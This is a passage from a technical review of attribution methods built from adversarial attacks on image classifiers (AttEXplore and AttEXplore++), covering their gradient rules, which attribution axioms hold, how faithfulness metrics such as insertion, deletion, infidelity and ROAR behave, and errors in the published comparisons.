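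In the table, $G(x)$ is the gradient of the loss at $x$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values.

| Attack | Rule for $g_t$ | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | $G(x_t)$ | Nothing; the ordinary white-box gradient |
| MIM | $\mu g_{t-1} + G(x_t)/\lVert G(x_t)\rVert_1$ | Momentum |
| MIG | $\mu g_{t-1} + \mathrm{IG}(x_t)/\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x_t)\rVert_1$ | Momentum, and integrated gradients in place of the gradient |
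| DIM | $\mathbb{E}_D[\nabla_x L(f(D(x_t)), y)]$ | Random resizing, $D$ |
| TIM | $\mathbb{E}_T[\nabla_x L(f(T(x_t)), y)]$ | Translation, $T$ |
| SI-NIM | $\mu g_{t-1} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i G_i/\lVert G_i\rVert_1$ | Momentum, with gradients $G_i$ from $m$ scaled copies of a look-ahead image |
| SIA | $\mathbb{E}_S[\nabla_x L(f(S(x_t)), y)]$ | Random transformations, $S$, that keep the image's structure |
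| GRA | Combines $G(x_t)$ with gradients at random neighbours | Neighbourhood sampling |

**Momentum.** MIM keeps a running total of past gradients, and $\mu$ sets how much of the old total survives each step. Consider two pixels over three steps, with $\mu = 1$ and gradients in arbitrary units. The first has gradients 0.3, −0.3 and 0.3, and the second has 0.2 each time. Without momentum, the sums of absolute values are 0.9 and 0.6, so the first pixel ranks higher. With momentum, the first pixel's running totals are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, summing to 0.6, and the second's are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, summing to 1.2, so the second ranks higher. Momentum therefore favours pixels whose gradients keep their sign along the path, just as AttEXplore's averaging favours pixels whose gradients keep their sign across variants.

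It also shifts the map's weight towards the start of the path. With $\mu = 1$ and ten steps, the gradient at the original image enters all ten running totals, while the last gradient enters only one. Dividing by the norm also gives early steps more relative weight. When a network classifies an image with great confidence, the loss gradient starts small and tends to grow as the confidence falls, so later steps can dominate the map in an ordinary attack. The division gives every step's gradient the same total size.

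MIG replaces the gradient with an integrated-gradients map of the current image. Ignoring momentum, the final map is a sum of integrated-gradients maps along the attack path, each in absolute value and scaled to the same total. This brings back the baseline that attack-based attribution was supposed to avoid. Zhu and colleagues do not name MIG's baseline. If it is black, black pixels again score zero, and the attack never changes them because the sign of zero is zero. AttEXplore++ uses MIG for two of its five models, which is a little surprising given that Zhu and colleagues object to arbitrary baselines.

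**Resizing, translation and scaling.** DIM randomly resizes the image before the network processes it. Unlike AttEXplore, it differentiates with respect to the image before the transformation, so each gradient is assigned to the correct pixel. The settings include a "diversity probability" of 0.5, presumably the chance that a random transformation is applied. Zhu and colleagues also describe this parameter as noise that protects privacy, apparently confusing it with differential privacy, which is also abbreviated DP.

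TIM averages gradients over shifted copies of the image. The rule in the table shifts each gradient back to the original position, so the average can stay sharp. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhu and colleagues describe TIM as convolving the gradient, which spreads each pixel's gradient over its neighbours. A map that accumulates convolved gradients loses fine detail, whether or not the model uses that detail.

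SI-NIM moves the image slightly in the direction of the momentum, then averages gradients computed at scaled copies of this look-ahead image. These copies may all lie off the attack path, so a pixel can receive credit for a gradient at a point the attack never reaches.

**Structural transformation.** SIA has the same form as DIM and TIM but draws from a wider set of random transformations, all of which keep the image's overall structure. The map gives more weight to pixels that matter under many of these transformations. If a transformation destroys a pattern the target relies on, that pattern contributes less to the average, even though it may have been essential to the decision about the original image.

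GRA samples neighbours uniformly from a box around the current image, with a half-width of $\beta\epsilon$, and combines their gradients with the image's own. With $\beta = 4$ and $\epsilon = 16$, each pixel of a neighbour can differ from the current image by up to 64 on the 255-point scale, which is a quarter of the full range and four times the largest change Kurakin and colleagues allowed in most of their experiments. Some of the gradients in the map therefore come from visibly noisy images.

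The paper lists two further attacks, FSPS and NAA. FSPS averages normalised gradients over frequency bands and adds momentum. NAA replaces the gradient of the loss with the gradient of a weighted attribution of the network's internal neurons, so a map built from it shows what those neurons respond to.

It is not entirely clear whether a plugged-in attack replaces AttEXplore's frequency variants or runs on top of them. In the rules, the symbol for the input is the one the first paper used for a variant, but it is defined as the input at step $t$. Replacement seems more likely, since the first paper's appendix describes the other attacks as alternative ways to explore the model's parameters.

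### Which model supplies the gradients

Zhu and colleagues mention a substitute model when they introduce these attacks in the AttEXplore++ paper, and a diagram in the AttEXplore paper shows a source model's decision boundary next to those of two target models. A reader could easily conclude that AttEXplore++ makes a map of one model with gradients from another.

The equations contain only one model. AttEXplore defines $L$, the function all its gradients come from, as the target model. AttEXplore++ defines $f$ as the network whose decision the map explains and uses the same $f$ in all its gradient rules. Neither paper defines a second network or names one in its experimental settings. In the ABE paper, which covers AttEXplore among many other methods, Zhu and colleagues give the general algorithm with a single "target model" that supplies both the steps and the gradients for the map.

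The instructions that Zhu and colleagues published with the AttEXplore code are consistent with this. The example command for making maps uses one model, Inception-v3. The scoring command has separate options for the scoring model and the model that produced the maps, so it could presumably score one model's maps on another, but the example sets both to Inception-v3.

AttEXplore and AttEXplore++ are therefore transferability-enhancing attacks with white-box access to the target. They use no substitute model and transfer no adversarial examples. They are probably mistaken for transfer-based attacks because of the attacks' names and history. In the ABE paper, for example, Zhu and colleagues contrast white-box attacks, which use one model's parameters, with black-box attacks, which account for differences between models. But additions such as momentum or random resizing work on any model with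 available gradients, and here that model is the target.

This helps faithfulness because every gradient in the map comes from the model being explained, not from a substitute that may respond to different pixels. But it doesn't serve the practical motive in the AttEXplore++ paper, which is that the parameters of real networks are often inaccessible. Someone without access to the target's gradients cannot run AttEXplore++ on it, and the paper's results don't show how good a map from a substitute would be.

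Zhu and colleagues also argue that continuing the attack after the label has changed, which helps the example fool other models, lets the explanation extend beyond how a single model decides. These extra steps take the path further past $f$'s decision boundary, but they still use only $f$ and add no information about how any other model decides.

### Which axioms survive

In an appendix to the AttEXplore paper, Zhu and colleagues use the same completeness argument as for the general sum, taking $g_t$ to be the gradient at $x_t$. In the algorithm, however, $g_t$ is the average over the variants. The proof therefore applies to the option they rejected, computing a fresh gradient at the current image.

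A one-variable loss, $L(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, shows the difference. Suppose the current value is 0.1 and the three variants are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Their gradients are 0, 1 and 1, so the average is 2/3. A step of 0.05 raises the loss by 0.05, but the score is about 0.033. If the current value is instead −0.1 and the variants are −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, the average gradient is 1/3. A step of 0.05 then gives a score of about 0.017, although the loss does not change. The scores can therefore add up to less or more than the change in loss, and smaller steps do not fix this if the spacing between the variants stays the same.

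Yavari and colleagues draw the same conclusion for FAMPE, which uses AttEXplore's steps and sum. They claim only approximate completeness, and only if the averaged gradient is close to the gradient at the current image. The ABE paper, however, marks AttEXplore as complete. The claims are compatible because ABE's general algorithm computes the map's gradient at the current image, whatever rule sets the step. Its completeness argument therefore applies to a version of AttEXplore that differs from the published one.

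DIM, TIM and SIA average gradients over random transformations, which gives the gradient of the average loss over those transformations. With small enough steps and enough samples, the map is complete for that average loss. It accounts for how the target responds to a family of altered images, which may differ from how it responds to the image itself. The same is approximately true of AttEXplore. It holds exactly for the added noise but not for the frequency factors, because AttEXplore differentiates with respect to the variant.

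Attacks that normalise their gradients lose completeness altogether. In MIM without momentum, the absolute gradients in each step add up to 1 after normalisation, so with $T$ steps of size $\epsilon/T$ and no clipping, the scores of every map add up to exactly $\epsilon$ for any image and model. Momentum changes this total, but the total still does not depend on how much the loss rose. The same is true of MIG, so the size of an AttEXplore++ map on Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16 does not measure the rise in loss. The ranking of pixels can still be useful, and most faithfulness tests use only the ranking.

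It is also doubtful that AttEXplore satisfies sensitivity. Zhu and colleagues argue that it does because the path captures the changes in the gradient, so the result cannot be zero. As Yavari and colleagues note, the axiom concerns an input and a baseline that differ in one feature, whereas an attack usually changes many. Exact completeness would imply sensitivity, but approximate completeness doesn't. A pixel with large gradients at every variant can also get a zero score if those gradients cancel, like the one with gradients 3, −3, 2 and −2.

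Implementation invariance holds up best. Yavari and colleagues show that two networks that compute the same function get the same FAMPE map if both runs use the same random draws and the networks are differentiable at the points involved. The argument covers AttEXplore and most of the attacks in AttEXplore+, because they use only outputs and input gradients. It doesn't cover NAA, which uses internal neurons, because these can differ between networks that compute the same function.

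AttEXplore could restore approximate completeness, without any assumption about the variants, by taking its steps from the averaged gradient and building the map from the gradient at the current image. This would add only 10 gradients to the existing 200. The scores could be negative again, because the two gradients can have opposite signs. But the averaged gradient would affect only the path, so the map would lose the direct smoothing that Zhu and colleagues wanted.

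## How faithfulness is measured

Completeness does not guarantee that a map assigns credit to the right pixels, so researchers also test maps on the target model. They have no correct map of a real network to compare with, so each test relies on an assumption about how a faithful map should behave, and tests with different assumptions can give conflicting results.

### Insertion and deletion scores

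Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the insertion and deletion scores alongside an attribution method that needs only a model's outputs. The deletion score measures how quickly the model loses confidence as the most important pixels disappear:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution, highest first.
2. Record the target model's confidence in the class it predicts for the full image.
3. Set the next $N$ pixels to a fixed value, such as black, and record the confidence again.
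4. Repeat until no original pixels remain.
5. Plot confidence against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

The insertion score is computed by restoring the original pixels in the same order that deletion removes them. The pseudo-code that Petsiuk and colleagues published starts from a blurred copy of the image. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Only the order of the pixels matters, so multiplying a whole map by ten changes neither score.

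The replacement value matters a lot. If pixels are revealed on a plain canvas, the edges of the revealed region can mislead the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch mistaken for a balloon. Starting from a blurred image reduces this problem but raises every method's insertion score. Petsiuk and colleagues don't use blur for deletion, because a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

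The step size $N$ also affects the score, since the order of pixels within one step has no effect. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that stop early, using only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Scores from papers with different settings are therefore not comparable.

The two scores can also rank the same maps differently. In this simplified example, an image has four pixels, A to D, and hidden pixels are black in both tests. Map 1 ranks the pixels A, B, C, D, and map 2 ranks them B, A, C, D. The confidences below are invented.

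| | Start | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | **0.40** |
| Deletion, map 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | **0.35** |
| Insertion, map 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.60** |
| Insertion, map 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.50** |

Straight lines join the points, so the first area is (0.8/2 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0/2)/4 = 0.40. Map 2 scores better on deletion and map 1 scores better on insertion. Pixel A alone brings the confidence to 0.5, but removing it from the full image lowers the confidence only slightly. Pixel B alone brings the confidence only to 0.1, but removing it lowers the confidence from 0.8 to 0.5. A map therefore scores well on insertion if it finds pixels that are sufficient for the decision, and on deletion if it finds pixels that are necessary for it.

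Insertion and deletion can also rank methods differently on real networks. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports ImageNet results for RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the network layer by layer. RISE scores better on insertion (0.50 against 0.28) but worse on deletion (0.044 against 0.014, where lower is better).

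Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove more generally that any two of infidelity (explained below), sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency is the drop in confidence when only the selected features remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed. These two measures resemble single points on the insertion and deletion curves. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness does not settle which altered inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour, or how to combine the results. Those choices have to be justified by the purpose of the explanation.

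Researchers disagree about which of Petsiuk and colleagues' two scores, deletion or insertion, to prefer. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion because it starts from the real image, and reports that sharper maps do better on deletion while more spread-out maps do better on insertion. Yavari and colleagues treat insertion as the main score because networks can react erratically when pixels are removed. Neither argument seems decisive, since both tests run the network on many images that look nothing like the original. A map has stronger support if it beats other maps on both scores rather than just one.

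### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use the scores themselves as well as their order. Let $\phi$ be the map, $f$ the model's output and $I$ a random change, which the test subtracts from the image $x$. Infidelity is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^T\phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the drop in output that the map predicts for this change, and the second is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better.

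Unlike insertion and deletion, infidelity depends on the scale of the map. Suppose $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$, the image is $(1,1)$, and one feature is removed at a time, each with equal probability. The output drops by 2 for the first feature and 1 for the second, so the map $(2,1)$ has an infidelity of zero. The map $(4,2)$ has the same proportions, but its errors are 2 and 1, so its infidelity is $(4+1)/2 = 2.5$. The map $(1,2)$ ranks the features in the wrong order but has a lower infidelity of 1.

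To remove this dependence, we can multiply each map by the factor that minimises its infidelity. Writing $\Delta$ for the actual drop, the infidelity of $c\phi$ is

$$c^2\,\mathbb{E}[(I^T\phi)^2] - 2c\,\mathbb{E}[(I^T\phi)\Delta] + \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2],$$

which is smallest at

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(I^T\phi)\Delta]}{\mathbb{E}[(I^T\phi)^2]}.$$

For $(4,2)$ this factor is 0.5 and the infidelity falls to zero. For $(1,2)$ it is 0.8 and the infidelity is still 0.9. According to InterpretDL, an explanation library, the code that Yeh and colleagues released includes this rescaling, but their paper does not. In Captum, another library, the rescaling is optional and off by default, according to its *Metrics* page. The "infidelity" reported in two papers could therefore be two different quantities.

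Rescaling matters for attack-based maps because some add up changes in loss, others add up changes in a class score, and methods that normalise their gradients have totals unrelated to either. Without rescaling, infidelity would partly reflect the maps' magnitudes. But rescaling cannot restore signs lost by summing absolute gradients. It can also hide sign errors, because $\beta$ can be negative. For example, the map $(-2,-1)$ has every sign wrong, yet $\beta = -1$ gives it a perfect score. Anyone who uses the rescaled version should therefore check that $\beta$ is positive.

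The result also depends on the choice of $I$. Yeh and colleagues show that if $I$ changes one pixel by a tiny amount, the gradient is the best possible map. If $I$ is always the full difference between the image and one baseline, a map is optimal exactly when it satisfies completeness, so it can score perfectly while crediting the wrong pixels. For photographs, they prefer to remove square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain.

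They also tested infidelity in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They made images with a picture of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one network to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people then used maps to guess which half a network relied on. They were right 53% of the time with integrated gradients, whose infidelity was 0.35, and 88% of the time with a map built to minimise infidelity. This is good evidence that infidelity can track faithfulness, although infidelity was measured here by removing either the left or the right half of the image, which suited the question unusually well.

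### Images unlike the training data

Removing pixels creates images unlike any in the training data, so a drop in confidence may mean that the removed pixels mattered, or only that the altered image is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels, but networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Much of the information was therefore still in the images, and most of the original drop came from their unfamiliarity.

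Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks on the altered images. The more accuracy these networks lose, the better the attribution method. The researchers trained five networks for each setting and compared every method with a random ranking of pixels. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking.

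ROAR takes a lot of compute. As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, it also scores different networks from the one the maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of the dataset's key features than a measure of one particular model.

Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model to 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label, and removed the uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining, as in ROAR, it held steady until the informative features began to be removed. They count this as a success for ROAR because it exposes a bad ranking. But all 16 features also contained a shared distracting signal, about ten times stronger than the informative one, and a linear model can use the uninformative features to cancel it out. If this model did so, it relied on those features, and the drop in accuracy without retraining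 correctly reflected that reliance.

ROAD (Remove and Debias), from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), keeps the original network and makes the altered images less unusual by using noisy linear imputation, which estimates the removed pixels from the remaining ones and adds noise. With this replacement, retraining made little difference to the ranking of attribution methods. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. Because ROAD doesn't need a retrained network, it is better suited to questions about a particular target model.

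### Coarse and blurry maps

A test that removes many pixels can measure the shape of the removed region instead of its importance to the model. The network can still recognise an object from the neighbouring pixels when the removed pixels are scattered, but removing a solid patch may erase an entire wing or head.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo show that the shape of the removed region can strongly affect ROAR scores. They removed half of each image at random from CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels but 28% when they removed a single rectangle. Neither choice used any information about a model, yet the rectangle would score far better as an explanation under ROAR because accuracy fell further.

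They then blurred attribution maps, or replaced each value with the largest one nearby, without using the image or the model. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, these changes cannot add information about the model to a map. They compared the altered and unaltered maps in 81 settings, which combined three datasets, nine kinds of map or baseline, and three removal levels.

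| Test | Better with largest nearby value | Better with blurring |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

These counts include small improvements, so they show how common the effect is, not how large. But Song and colleagues also measured each map's total variation, which is low when neighbouring pixels have similar scores. Among the unaltered maps, total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal level. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports similar evidence from an earlier experiment, in which smoothing a detailed map brought its ROAR results level with those of coarser methods.

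A better score after blurring is sometimes justified. A noisy map may contain the right information but rank individual pixels badly, and blurring can improve the ranking without adding information. However, the rectangle shows that shape alone can produce a large gain in score.

Some transferability-enhancing attacks average or spread out gradients, which may produce smoother maps, and a higher faithfulness score might come from that smoothness. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR results. It would also help to blur the white-box map until it is as smooth as the transfer-based one, and then compare them again.

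Song and colleagues mention two other recent proposals. F-Fidelity (2025) is a framework for evaluating faithfulness more robustly, and FRIES (2025) estimates how inconsistent the faithfulness metrics are.

### Accidental adversarial examples

Like an adversarial attack, a deletion test changes pixels until the model no longer makes its original prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible. A map can therefore get a good (low) deletion score if removing its top pixels happens to create an adversarial example.

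Maps built from attacks are especially prone to this problem because they rank pixels by how strongly the loss responds to them. To a first approximation, turning pixel $i$ black changes the loss by $-x_i g_i$, where $x_i$ is its brightness and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss. Blackening a bright pixel with a large negative gradient therefore raises the loss, as a crude attack step would, while blackening one with a large positive gradient lowers it. A sum of absolute gradients ranks both kinds of pixel highly, so their effects partly cancel. The problem is probably worst for maps whose signs match the change that the test makes. The approximation is rough, since turning a pixel black usually changes it far more than an attack would.

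A low deletion score can be misleading, and a single deletion curve can't show when it is. If the target model relies on a fragile pattern that people cannot see, a faithful map should highlight that pattern, and the score should be low. The score is misleading if the model did not rely on the highlighted pixels in the original image and reacts only to the black dots that replace them.

Yavari and colleagues respond by making insertion their main score and deletion a secondary one. This avoids most of the problem, but the deletion score remains as unreliable as before. Insertion can also create false evidence, though starting from a blurred image makes this less likely. ROAD's imputation addresses the problem more directly because it avoids isolated black dots. A simple check is to repeat the deletion test with black, grey and imputed pixels. If a map outperforms other maps only with black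 pixels, its advantage may have little to do with what the model used in the original image.

### Localization

Localization tests compare a map with a box that a person has drawn around the object. Yavari and colleagues use two of them. The pointing game counts how often the pixel with the highest absolute score falls inside a box. The energy ratio is the share of the map's total that falls inside:

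$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \mathrm{boxes}} |A_i|}{\sum_i |A_i|}.$$

A random map scored about 0.49 on both the energy ratio and the pointing game because the boxes covered about 49% of the average image. An energy ratio of 0.6 is therefore only modestly better than chance.

Localization tests measure how well a map agrees with the annotator. A faithful map can score poorly because it highlights background that the network uses, such as the leaf in the cabbage butterfly example. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same point about a car on a road. A map could also highlight the car perfectly, and so score well, even if the network ignored the car. Localization tests are still used, and *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) bases its main performance claim on them.

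Localization can still serve as a second check, because it does not depend on how the model reacts to strange images. Yavari and colleagues needed such a check because their method, FAMPE, can use a short insertion test to choose its settings for each image. When it does, a high insertion score is partly a result of that choice. Their gains on insertion carried over only partly to localization. We cannot tell from this gap which score is right, since a faithful map of a network that relies on the background should localize badly.

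### Scoring a map from a substitute model

Faithfulness is agreement with the target model, so a map made with a substitute must be scored on the target. If $A_S$ is the substitute's map and $f_T$ is the target, the test should rank pixels by $A_S$ and record $f_T$'s confidence. Scoring $A_S$ on the substitute measures only how well the map explains the substitute.

A map's faithfulness score can depend heavily on which network is used to test it. Yeh and colleagues' two bird and frog networks were both more than 95% accurate, but one relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Suppose the caption network is the target and the picture network is the substitute. When picture and caption agree, the two networks will usually predict the same class. A faithful map of the substitute highlights the picture and would score well on the substitute. On the target, restoring the picture first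 should barely change confidence, which should rise only once the caption is restored.

Insertion, deletion, infidelity and ROAD can all follow this rule, but ROAR cannot because it replaces the target with newly trained networks. A substitute's map could score well on ROAR just by highlighting features that are useful throughout the dataset. Localization doesn't use a model, so a map gets the same score whichever network it is meant to explain.

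Insertion, deletion and infidelity can be computed from the target model's outputs, without access to its gradients. Someone who has to use a substitute model to make a map can therefore still score it on the target, provided the target returns confidences as well as labels. Scoring takes one query for each altered image.

Comparing the substitute's map with the target's map is a poor replacement for scoring. Yeh and colleagues made maps of a ResNet-50 before and after randomizing its final layer, which destroys its ability to tell classes apart. For gradient and integrated-gradients maps, with and without smoothing, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.10 to 0.18. When they took absolute values first, the correlation was 0.57 to 0.62. Many attack-based maps are sums of absolute gradients, so maps from two models could look alike even if the models base their decisions on different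 features.

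## What the published comparisons show

Zhu and colleagues conclude from their AttEXplore++ experiments that more transferable attacks produce better attribution maps. They ran every attack on the target model, so their results concern only maps made from the target's own gradients, not maps from a substitute model.

### Replacing the attack in AttEXplore

In the AttEXplore paper, Zhu and colleagues replaced the method's frequency variants with six other attacks and scored the resulting attribution maps on 1,000 ImageNet images. Each cell gives the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better).

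| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoAttack | 0.3959 / 0.0422 | 0.2584 / 0.0457 | 0.2121 / 0.0312 |
| PGD | 0.4020 / 0.0370 | 0.2901 / 0.0294 | 0.2258 / 0.0199 |
| MI (momentum) | 0.3980 / 0.0414 | 0.2606 / 0.0447 | 0.2137 / 0.0304 |
| DI (resizing) | 0.4007 / 0.0416 | 0.2908 / 0.0427 | 0.2283 / 0.0310 |
| TI (translation) | 0.3943 / 0.0344 | 0.3229 / 0.0348 | 0.2511 / 0.0268 |
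| SI-NI (scaling) | 0.4418 / 0.0314 | 0.3134 / 0.0292 | 0.2564 / 0.0227 |
| NAA (neurons) | 0.4360 / 0.0340 | 0.3058 / 0.0381 | 0.2559 / 0.0248 |
| AttEXplore | 0.4644 / 0.0313 | 0.4021 / 0.0308 | 0.3097 / 0.0237 |

The "NoAttack" version presumably takes its steps with the plain gradient, as MFABA does. MFABA's scores in the AttEXplore++ paper (0.3961 and 0.0400 on Inception-v3) are almost the same as those of the "NoAttack" version.

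AttEXplore has the highest insertion score on all three networks. Its lead over PGD is 16% on Inception-v3 and nearly 40% on the other two. The other attacks help much less, and only SI-NI and NAA among them beat PGD on all three networks. Momentum hardly changes the "NoAttack" score, and on Inception-v3 momentum, resizing and translation all score slightly below PGD. The order differs for deletion, with PGD best on VGG-16 and SI-NI narrowly ahead of it on ResNet-50.

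### Nine attacks on five models

The AttEXplore++ paper repeats the experiment with nine attacks and adds two transformers. These are the insertion scores, with the original AttEXplore in the last row.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MaxViT-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.4056 | 0.2713 | 0.2162 | 0.4567 | 0.3555 |
| PGD | 0.4069 | 0.3015 | 0.2422 | 0.5403 | 0.3669 |
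| MIM | 0.4186 | 0.2855 | 0.2241 | 0.4065 | 0.3255 |
| DIM | 0.4315 | 0.3265 | 0.2424 | 0.3960 | 0.3598 |
| SIA | 0.3952 | 0.2867 | 0.2107 | 0.4545 | 0.3610 |
| SI-NIM | 0.4601 | 0.3398 | 0.2762 | 0.4154 | 0.3570 |
| TIM | 0.4366 | 0.3511 | 0.2736 | 0.4116 | 0.3868 |
| MIG | 0.5335 | 0.4348 | 0.3494 | 0.5251 | 0.4977 |
| GRA | 0.4968 | 0.4377 | 0.3257 | 0.6363 | 0.4096 |
| AttEXplore | 0.4614 | 0.4116 | 0.3032 | 0.5882 | 0.4724 |

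The seven attacks with transferability additions beat PGD's insertion score in 20 of 35 cases. GRA beats PGD on all five models and MIG beats it on four, while the other five attacks have a mixed record. SIA scores below PGD on every model, and every attack except GRA scores below PGD on MaxViT-T. One of the 20 wins, DIM's on VGG-16, is by 0.0002, and Zhu and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

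Deletion scores are worse than PGD's in 30 of the 35 cases, sometimes by a wide margin. On ResNet-50, for example, PGD scores 0.0316 and DIM 0.0647. The seven attacks beat PGD on both insertion and deletion only four times: SI-NIM on Inception-v3, GRA on MaxViT-T, and MIG and GRA on ViT-B/16. Zhu and colleagues treat insertion as the main score, but the worse deletion scores still weaken the case for these attacks.

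The choice of baseline also matters, since the seven attacks beat BIM on insertion in 27 of 35 cases but beat PGD in only 20. PGD beats BIM on both scores on all five models, although neither uses any of the additions in question. If PGD differs from BIM mainly in its random start, a small detail unrelated to transferability can raise insertion by as much as 0.08 (on MaxViT-T).

The best evidence for a transferability-enhancing attack comes from AttEXplore, which beats PGD on both insertion and deletion for all five models. The evidence for the newer AttEXplore++ is weaker because its insertion scores are 5% to 16% higher than AttEXplore's, but its deletion scores are 14% to 72% worse.

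Choosing the best attack for each model on the same images used for scoring also raises AttEXplore++'s results. Its insertion score averages 0.491 over the five models, against 0.447 for AttEXplore. Using MIG for all five would give 0.468, and using GRA would give 0.461, so more than half of the improvement depends on choosing the attack separately for each model.

Zhu and colleagues make some errors in discussing these results. They credit GRA with the best insertion score on ViT-B/16, 0.4977, but that score is MIG's, and GRA's is 0.4096. They name MIG as the best attack on ResNet-50, where GRA is slightly ahead. They also say that AttEXplore++ uses GRA on VGG-16, but the scores they report for it there are MIG's. These errors do not change the overall result, but they make the link between the attacks and the scores look more consistent than it is. The figures come from the 2024 preprint,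 and Yavari and colleagues cite a 2026 journal version.

### Do more transferable attacks score higher?

To test Zhu and colleagues' conclusion, we need to know how well each attack transfers. Neither paper reports this for its own attacks, but Wang and colleagues measured it in their benchmark of transfer-based attacks. They made the adversarial examples on ResNet-50 in ten steps and tested them on other networks.

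The transfer rates below are averages over the seven other networks without special defences. The benchmark's own averages also include ResNet-50 itself and five defences, which makes the differences between attacks smaller. AttEXplore is listed with the transfer rate of the spectrum simulation attack, from which it takes its frequency variants. SI-NIM is listed with the rate of its closest equivalent in the benchmark, which also averages over scaled copies. The benchmark's gradient-based attacks do not include PGD.

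| Attack | Transfer rate from ResNet-50 | Insertion on ResNet-50 | Deletion on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 81.0% | 0.2867 | 0.0485 |
| AttEXplore | 75.6% | 0.4116 | 0.0310 |
| GRA | 71.7% | 0.4377 | 0.0353 |
| DIM | 50.9% | 0.3265 | 0.0647 |
| SI-NIM | 48.5% | 0.3398 | 0.0404 |
| MIG | 48.4% | 0.4348 | 0.0366 |
| MIM | 34.3% | 0.2855 | 0.0567 |
| TIM | 31.1% | 0.3511 | 0.0571 |
| BIM | 19.6% | 0.2713 | 0.0441 |

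Transfer rate is only weakly related to faithfulness. Its rank correlation is 0.35 with both insertion and deletion, counting lower deletion scores as better. With only nine attacks, a correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance.

SIA is the clearest counterexample because it transfers best but has one of the lowest insertion scores. Without it, the correlation between transferability and insertion score rises to 0.60, so transferability may be somewhat related to map quality. But MIG has a far higher insertion score than SI-NIM or DIM, although it transfers only about as well as SI-NIM and slightly worse than DIM. This comparison is rough because Zhu and colleagues may have used different settings from the benchmark's, which could change how well the attacks transfer.

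MIG's success probably has a cause other than transferability. Ren, Zhao and colleagues find in *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path* that existing attacks based on integrated gradients have limited transferability. MIG's map sums many integrated-gradients maps, which could improve it regardless of transferability.

GRA, MIG and AttEXplore have the three highest insertion scores on ResNet-50, possibly because they all use gradients from images well away from the current one, either noisy copies of it or points between it and a baseline. GRA's insertion score rose on every model as Zhu and colleagues widened the neighbourhood it samples from. Averaging many gradients seems to matter less, since AttEXplore still scores 0.4536 on Inception-v3 with one variant per step. However, SIA also computes gradients on altered images and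 scores poorly, so the kind of alteration must matter too.

SmoothGrad, which uses noisy copies of the image but no attack, beats AttEXplore++ on MaxViT-T in both insertion (0.6432 against 0.6368) and deletion (0.1119 against 0.1750), even though Zhu and colleagues describe AttEXplore++ as superior on all five models. On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad's insertion score is only 0.2330, so noise alone does not explain the results on convolutional networks.

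A better test would measure how well each attack transfers under the settings used to make the maps. It would also compare attacks that sample equally noisy images but differ in transferability.

### ABE's comparison

In the ABE paper (May 2025), Zhu and colleagues claim more broadly that black-box attacks often explain a model better than white-box attacks. By "black-box" they mean attacks designed to transfer, such as MIG and GRA. They again run these attacks on the target model, so the comparison does not test substitute models.

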